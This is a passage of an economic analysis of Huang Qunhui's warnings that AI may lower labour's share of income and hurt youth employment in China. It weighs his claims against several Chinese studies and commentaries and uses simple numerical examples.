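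The report gives no figures for any of them, but the growth of superstar firms could reduce labour's share even if no firm changed how it divides its income. If a superstar firm pays 30 per cent of its value added in wages, an ordinary firm pays 60 per cent, and each produces half the total, workers receive 45 per cent of the total. If the superstar firm's portion grows to 70 per cent, workers receive 39 per cent.

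Huang inferred a market failure from the conflict between what is profitable for a single firm and what is good for the economy. A firm that replaces staff with software keeps the savings and loses very few of its own customers. If thousands of firms do the same, many households have less to spend, and all the firms may sell less. Wang and Wu similarly argue that it may be reasonable for each firm to limit hiring, but that the combined effect leaves young people without first jobs.

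Not all economists would call this a market failure. Replacing workers hurts them, but the savings can lower prices or pay for investment that creates other jobs. The argument is stronger when demand is already weak and displaced workers cannot easily find new work, which is roughly how Huang describes China. He concluded that the government needed to regulate.

He advised using AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, he urged caution about how widely, forcefully and quickly firms introduced it, to limit the effect on employees. This advice is sensible for a mine or a chemical plant, where a machine can spare someone an injury. It is harder to apply to a clothing factory, which may lose orders to cheaper countries if it does not automate. In July he expressed hope that AI would revive traditional industries, but many of these are labour-intensive,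 so his caution would limit that revival.

The *Securities Times* reporter mentions, as background, two policy documents from October 2026, on advanced productive forces and on keeping growth job-friendly as AI spreads. Both came out before the speech, and the article does not attribute either to Huang.

The official *Economic Daily* published a more optimistic view nine days later. In *中国AI发展决不是“少数人的盛宴”*, 金观平 (2026) criticized foreign media for doubting that AI would raise employment and incomes in China. The commentary acknowledged some short-term pain but said the country was already developing AI in a balanced and gradual way. It did not mention Huang, who also favours gradual adoption. The main difference is that he treats inclusive growth as a challenge China still has to meet.

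In the published interview and speech, Huang did not discuss technical AI safety risks, such as systems that escape human control or help criminals attack computer networks. Both events were about industry or investment, so his silence is no evidence of what he thinks about those risks.

### AI and labour's share of income

Of the three polarizations, the fall in labour's share is the most important for Huang Qunhui's wider argument, because it would connect AI to weak consumer demand. Huang Yiping, dean of Peking University's National School of Development, also predicted in July 2026 that labour's share might keep falling, because the owners of capital and technology would take most of the gains (程姝雯 2026, *黄益平：AI重塑收入分配，建议平稳化解职业迭代冲击*). He cited the first industrial revolution as a precedent, when output per person grew while real wages stagnated for a long time. Labour's share recovered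 only after 1870, with the help of trade unions and social insurance.

This precedent shows that the effect is possible and that institutions can reverse it. Recent research is less definite about AI. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) review the theory and evidence in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* and find that automation lowers labour's share by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks for people raise it. Work that machines can't do may also become relatively expensive and absorb more of total spending, which helps the people who do it. They conclude that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether firms adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, workers' skills, and the rules of the labour market. A falling labour share is therefore a plausible result of AI, but Huang stated it with more certainty than this evidence supports.

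His claim about workers is also open to dispute. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025), in *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析*, agree that AI is very likely to widen income gaps in China. But Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) reports that knowledge-intensive white-collar workers are affected first, whereas Huang emphasized people with operational skills. Both could be right if he was thinking of industrial robots and older digital systems as well as recent AI.

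Liu Dongsheng and Yuan Yuan (2026), in *人工智能、技能剥离与企业收入差距*, used online job advertisements and annual reports to find a more hopeful pattern inside Chinese listed companies. Where firms used more AI, ordinary employees' average pay rose significantly and managers' pay changed much less, so the gap between them narrowed. Demand for skills such as solving complex problems explained part of the rise.

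Labour's share of a firm's value added can fall even when pay rises. If value added rises from 100 to 120 and the wage bill from 50 to 54, workers earn more, but their share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. The pay gap inside a company also excludes people who couldn't get a job there because of AI.
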